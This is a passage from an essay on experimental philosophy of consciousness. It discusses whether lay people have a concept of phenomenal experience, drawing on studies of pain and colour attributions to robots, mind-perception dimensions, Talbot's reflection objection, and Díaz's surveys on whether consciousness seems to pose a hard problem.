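| People grant feelings to both | They have only a functional concept; they have a phenomenal concept but apply it by functional cues; they believe that the robot feels |
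| People deny feelings to both | The story or the question is faulty; they think nobody can know what another being feels |
| People grant the robot one felt state and deny it another | They have separate concepts of felt states but no general one; they take one question to be about processing information; they locate one of the qualities outside the mind; they believe that the robot has some feelings and lacks others |

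*People deny feelings only to the robot.* This is the pattern in the invented data, and it best supports a phenomenal concept. Equivalence tests make it less likely that a difference in function explains the pattern, and asking about happiness helps to rule out the explanation that people think of pain as a condition of flesh. The cultural belief that robots can't feel is harder to rule out. Fiala, Arico and Nichols expected this belief to make people resist ascribing any mental states to robots. Sytsma points out that it covers only pain and emotion, so someone who holds it could still say that a robot sees. By the same reasoning, the belief alone could produce the whole interaction in the invented data, since it doesn't cover detecting damage.

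Anyone who understands "robots can't feel pain" must have some concept of feeling, but it could be a functional one, because the robots in factories and older films usually don't wince, limp or complain. The experimenter could therefore add a state that no saying mentions, such as seeing an after-image, or replace the robot with an invented alien. If the difference remained, it would be unlikely to come from a saying about robots.

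Participants may give the robot and the person the same pain rating for different reasons. Some use "pain" for whatever plays the role of pain. Others distinguish feeling from that role but treat behaviour as a reliable sign of feeling. Still others agree with Chalmers that the right functional organisation always brings experience with it. Repeating the experiment with more people would not separate these groups, because they all give the same answer.

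The question about the prizewinner's copy could separate some of them. If they are told that none of David's reactions feels like anything to him, people who had relied on behaviour only as a sign should deny that he is happy about his good news, while people with a purely functional concept should not. The experimenter needs a calibration group here too, because the pair may be too similar to reveal the concept in anyone.

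*People deny feelings to both.* If most participants deny that a burnt human felt pain, something has gone wrong. They may have found the sentence odd or thought the burn was trivial. Some may have given low ratings because they think nobody can know what goes on in another mind. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, lists this among the intuitions that make consciousness seem puzzling. A participant who applies it even to someone whose behaviour is clear probably distinguishes feeling from behaviour. A "can't tell" option would separate these participants from those who mean that David felt nothing.

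*People say the robot has one felt state but not another.* Lay participants said that the robot Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery inferred that these participants lacked the philosophers' general concept of phenomenal consciousness. This follows only if anyone who has the concept will think that a robot feels either everything or nothing. That condition seems too strong, because some people are born unable to feel pain, and we readily suppose that they see red. A participant could similarly believe that a camera gives Jimmy colour experiences but that nothing in his arm gives him pain.

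Chalmers explains the result differently, using the two readings of everyday mental words. In the same article, he says that "pain" suggests the phenomenal reading more strongly than "see" does, so we should expect this result. To show that people have a general concept of phenomenal consciousness, an experimenter would have to show that they attribute many different felt states less readily to a robot than to a person, but attribute unfelt states equally readily to both.

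### How people group mental states

Psychologists have looked for such groupings without matched pairs. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, showed people photographs and short descriptions of characters, including a frog, a fetus, a robot and God. Participants compared the characters two at a time on one of 18 mental capacities, for example by saying whether a frog or a fetus was more capable of feeling hunger. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* reports 2,399 participants.

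The researchers found that two dimensions, which they called "experience" and "agency", accounted for most of the differences between characters. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, rage, desire, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. According to Reuter, the two together explained 97 per cent of the variance in the data.

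This looks much like the philosophers' division between felt and unfelt states. But seeing colours, which later caused most of the problems, was not on the list of capacities. Nearly everything under "experience" is an emotion, a bodily need or a sensation, though the dimension also included having a distinctive personality, which doesn't seem to be a feeling. So people may have been thinking about something narrower than feeling, such as being an animal with needs, or something broader.

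Later studies found three groups instead of two. Reuter describes one from 2017 by Kara Weisman and colleagues, who thought it a weakness that each of Gray's participants had judged only one capacity. They gave each participant a single entity, such as a beetle or a robot, and asked about a wide range of capacities. In 2019 Bertram Malle used a larger set of capacities and simpler questions, all of the form "Is the agent capable of X?", and found roughly the same three groups:

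| Group | Capacities that went together |
|---|---|
| Body | feeling hungry, feeling pain, experiencing fear |
| Heart | feeling embarrassed, proud or disrespected |
| Mind | seeing, remembering, making choices |

Felt states appear in all three groups. Reuter thinks the separate group for emotions is less of a problem than it seems, because philosophers think that many emotions both feel a certain way and are about something. If so, people who had concepts of both features could well put emotions in a group of their own. This explains the "heart" group but not why seeing belongs with remembering and choosing. Reuter thinks that may be because people asked about seeing focus on the object they see, not on the experience of seeing it.

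However, neither result is much evidence of whether people have the concept. States can be grouped together in the ratings even if people have no concept that unites them. Someone who had never thought about mammals as a class would still say that animals with fur tend to suckle their young. People can also have a concept whose instances aren't grouped together. For example, people have the concept of a red thing, but a survey of what shops sell would not group tomatoes with fire engines.

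The entities in grouping studies are also mismatched. A frog differs from God in its body, behaviour and abilities as well as in what it might feel, so any of these differences could produce the dimensions. These studies are more useful for choosing which states to test with a matched pair of entities. An experimenter could take a felt and an unfelt state from each group, such as feeling hungry and running low on energy, feeling embarrassed and knowing one has broken a rule, or seeing an after-image and remembering a number. If participants denied the robot every felt state but attributed the unfelt ones to it, neither bodily need nor emotion could explain the result, and a general concept of feeling would be the most natural explanation.

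### Are quick answers the right kind of judgement?

According to Sytsma, the philosopher Brian Talbot objected that the answers in the Jimmy experiment came from fast, automatic thinking, and that only answers from slow, deliberate thinking could support Sytsma and Machery's conclusion. Similarly, someone who quickly says that 91 is a prime number may still have the concept of a prime and see the mistake on reflection (91 is 7 times 13).

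Talbot's objection is weaker against Sytsma and Machery's argument that felt experience is not obvious to everyone, because something obvious should also affect quick answers. It is stronger when the question is only whether people have the concept, because they could have it without using it in the first few seconds.

Sytsma and Machery (2011) replied to Talbot in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, citing the three experiments with the Cognitive Reflection Test and the barely legible printout. Most people in these experiments still said that Jimmy saw the colour of the box, so a little more care probably wouldn't reverse the answers about seeing. All three experiments asked only about seeing, so they don't show whether more care would change the answers about pain, or the difference between the two.

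The measure of reflection is also rough. Sytsma and Machery counted people as reflective if they solved even one of the three problems. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that poor scores may come from rational processes. If so, the test doesn't reliably separate careful thinkers from careless ones. Talbot (2012), in *The irrelevance of dispositions and difficulty to intuitions about the “hard problem” of consciousness*, argued that neither a person's tendency to reflect nor the difficulty of the text is relevant evidence.

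Fiala, Arico and Nichols interpret the same answers in nearly the opposite way. In their model, people quickly classify something as an agent if it has a face, moves in a distinctive way or behaves responsively, and this inclines them to ascribe all kinds of mental states to it, including pain. Slower thinking can then overrule the inclination. On this model, the people who denied that Jimmy felt pain had already reflected. Sytsma tentatively accepts that they had, but admits that the reflection experiments don't prove it, because fast and slow thinking might lead to the same answer.

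More reflection may not help, because a participant can think carefully about cameras and coloured boxes without considering what it is like to see a colour. A better test of Talbot's objection would be to randomly assign some people to answer at once and others to spend several minutes recalling a burn or looking at an after-image before they judge the two Davids. The experimenter would then compare the interaction in the two conditions. This requires a large sample. With 50 people in each of the eight cells and the same standard deviation as before, the standard error is 0.72, so the experiment would reliably detect only a change of about two points. With 300 per cell, it could detect a change of about 0.8.

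### What a result would mean for the hard problem

Sytsma and Machery claimed that their findings undermine a common justification for thinking the hard problem is real, namely that felt experience is obvious to everybody. This claim is limited, and reasonable if the findings hold up.

Chalmers objects that this research has mostly asked about the wrong beliefs. He calls people's inclinations to find consciousness especially puzzling "problem intuitions". The central ones are that physical processes leave consciousness unexplained and that consciousness isn't physical. Asking people whether a robot is conscious doesn't test for these intuitions, because someone could give any answer whether they find consciousness easy or hard to explain. Chalmers calls the task of explaining why people have problem intuitions the meta-problem of consciousness, and he thinks it arises even if people have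 only separate concepts of pain, colour and so on.

Chalmers (2020), in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, holds that a good majority of people are inclined to have these intuitions, at least among reflective people in contemporary Western cultures. Díaz tested this claim in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*. In the first of four studies, 58 people read that every experience of pain involves activity in one region of the brain, and that where in the region the activity occurs determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a parallel story about water and H2O, then rated from 1 to 6 whether the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and whether the feeling of pain is just that activity.

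About 81 per cent agreed with the first statement and 79 per cent with the second. The average rating for full explanation was 4.38 for both pain and water. For identity it was 4.33 for pain and 4.59 for water, not a significant difference. So people were hardly more doubtful about pain than about a standard example of successful science. A second study varied how much scientific background its 64 participants read. Again, roughly four in five agreed with both statements about pain, though agreement was somewhat stronger for water.

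The answers changed when the story included the philosophical question. In the third study, 60 people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective and that the relation between them is controversial. Now only 47 per cent agreed that the brain activity fully explains pain, and 57 per cent agreed that pain is just that activity. Of the 26 people who denied that pain is just brain activity, 15 said something like "pain is more than just neural activity", and 15 said that the science was too undeveloped (four gave both reasons). Díaz acknowledges that the coders often disagreed about how to classify the reasons.

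In the last study, 119 people rated two statements in favour of a physical account and two against it, this time from 1 to 7. Of these people, 48 per cent leaned towards the physical account and 41 per cent leaned against it. People who thought the science was good or complete were less likely to see a special problem, while scores for reflection and for attention to one's own feelings made no significant difference. Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread, that when they occur they come from doubts about the science, and that this suggests there is no hard problem.

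Díaz's results are good evidence that problem intuitions are far from universal. But 41 per cent is a large minority, and the separate ratings are more favourable to Chalmers than the total:

| Statement about brain activity and pain | Average (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| The feeling of pain is just the activity | 4.66 |
| The feeling of pain is a different thing from the activity | 3.70 |
| The activity fully explains the properties of pain | 4.24 |
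| The activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain | 4.33 |

People leaned towards saying that pain is brain activity but were evenly divided about whether the activity explains it. On average they agreed slightly with both statements about explanation, which seem to contradict each other. Some of this agreement may come from the usual tendency to agree with survey statements. People may also distinguish the properties of pain from what it is like to feel it, as philosophers do.

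Chalmers predicted in 2018 that intuitions about explanation would be more common than intuitions that consciousness is not physical, and Díaz's data fit this. Participants agreed more strongly that the activity cannot explain what pain is like than that pain is a different thing from the activity. The gap was 0.63 points, or about four standard errors, although the two sentences also differ in wording.

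The link with doubts about the science is hard to interpret because the causation could run in either direction. Someone who is convinced that pain can't be brain activity may think less of a study that seems to show it is. Díaz tried to rule this out by checking whether familiarity with one's own experience explained the link, and found no sign that it did. But the measure of familiarity consisted of three statements about emotional life, such as being able to feel close to someone in silence, and a person could agree with all three without ever having wondered what pain is.

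More importantly for the matched-pair experiments, Díaz assumed that participants had the concept of phenomenal consciousness and tested only what they believed about it. Agreeing that pain is just brain activity doesn't show that someone lacks the concept, since many materialists have it. People could therefore judge the person and the robot very differently and still see no hard problem.

Showing what people believe about consciousness also falls well short of showing what consciousness is. Sękowski and Rorot (2021), in *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, argue that the value of intuitions as evidence depends on what one takes intuitions to be. If they are ordinary beliefs, the belief that consciousness is hard to explain has no more authority than the belief that the earth is flat, and its popularity does not give it any. If they come from some special access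 to our own minds, they may be better evidence, but this assumes much of what the realist about consciousness wants to prove.

Differences between people are still awkward for realists, who think the hard problem is real. Irvine argues in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem* that realists have to say how the explanation of people's intuitions connects with consciousness when the intuitions vary so much. If consciousness produces them and everybody is conscious, it is unclear why only some people have them. Chalmers replies that a person may have the intuition but reject it for other reasons, as a physicalist might. He admits that this may not be true of everyone who rejects it, but says the intuitions would need explaining even if only some people had them.

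A positive result would have equally limited consequences. If people clearly distinguished between two entities they believed were functionally alike, and did so for many felt states, it would be hard to maintain that their words for those states express only functional concepts. That would support philosophers who say the hard problem starts from an everyday idea. But materialists who don't define mental words by causal roles could accept all of this.
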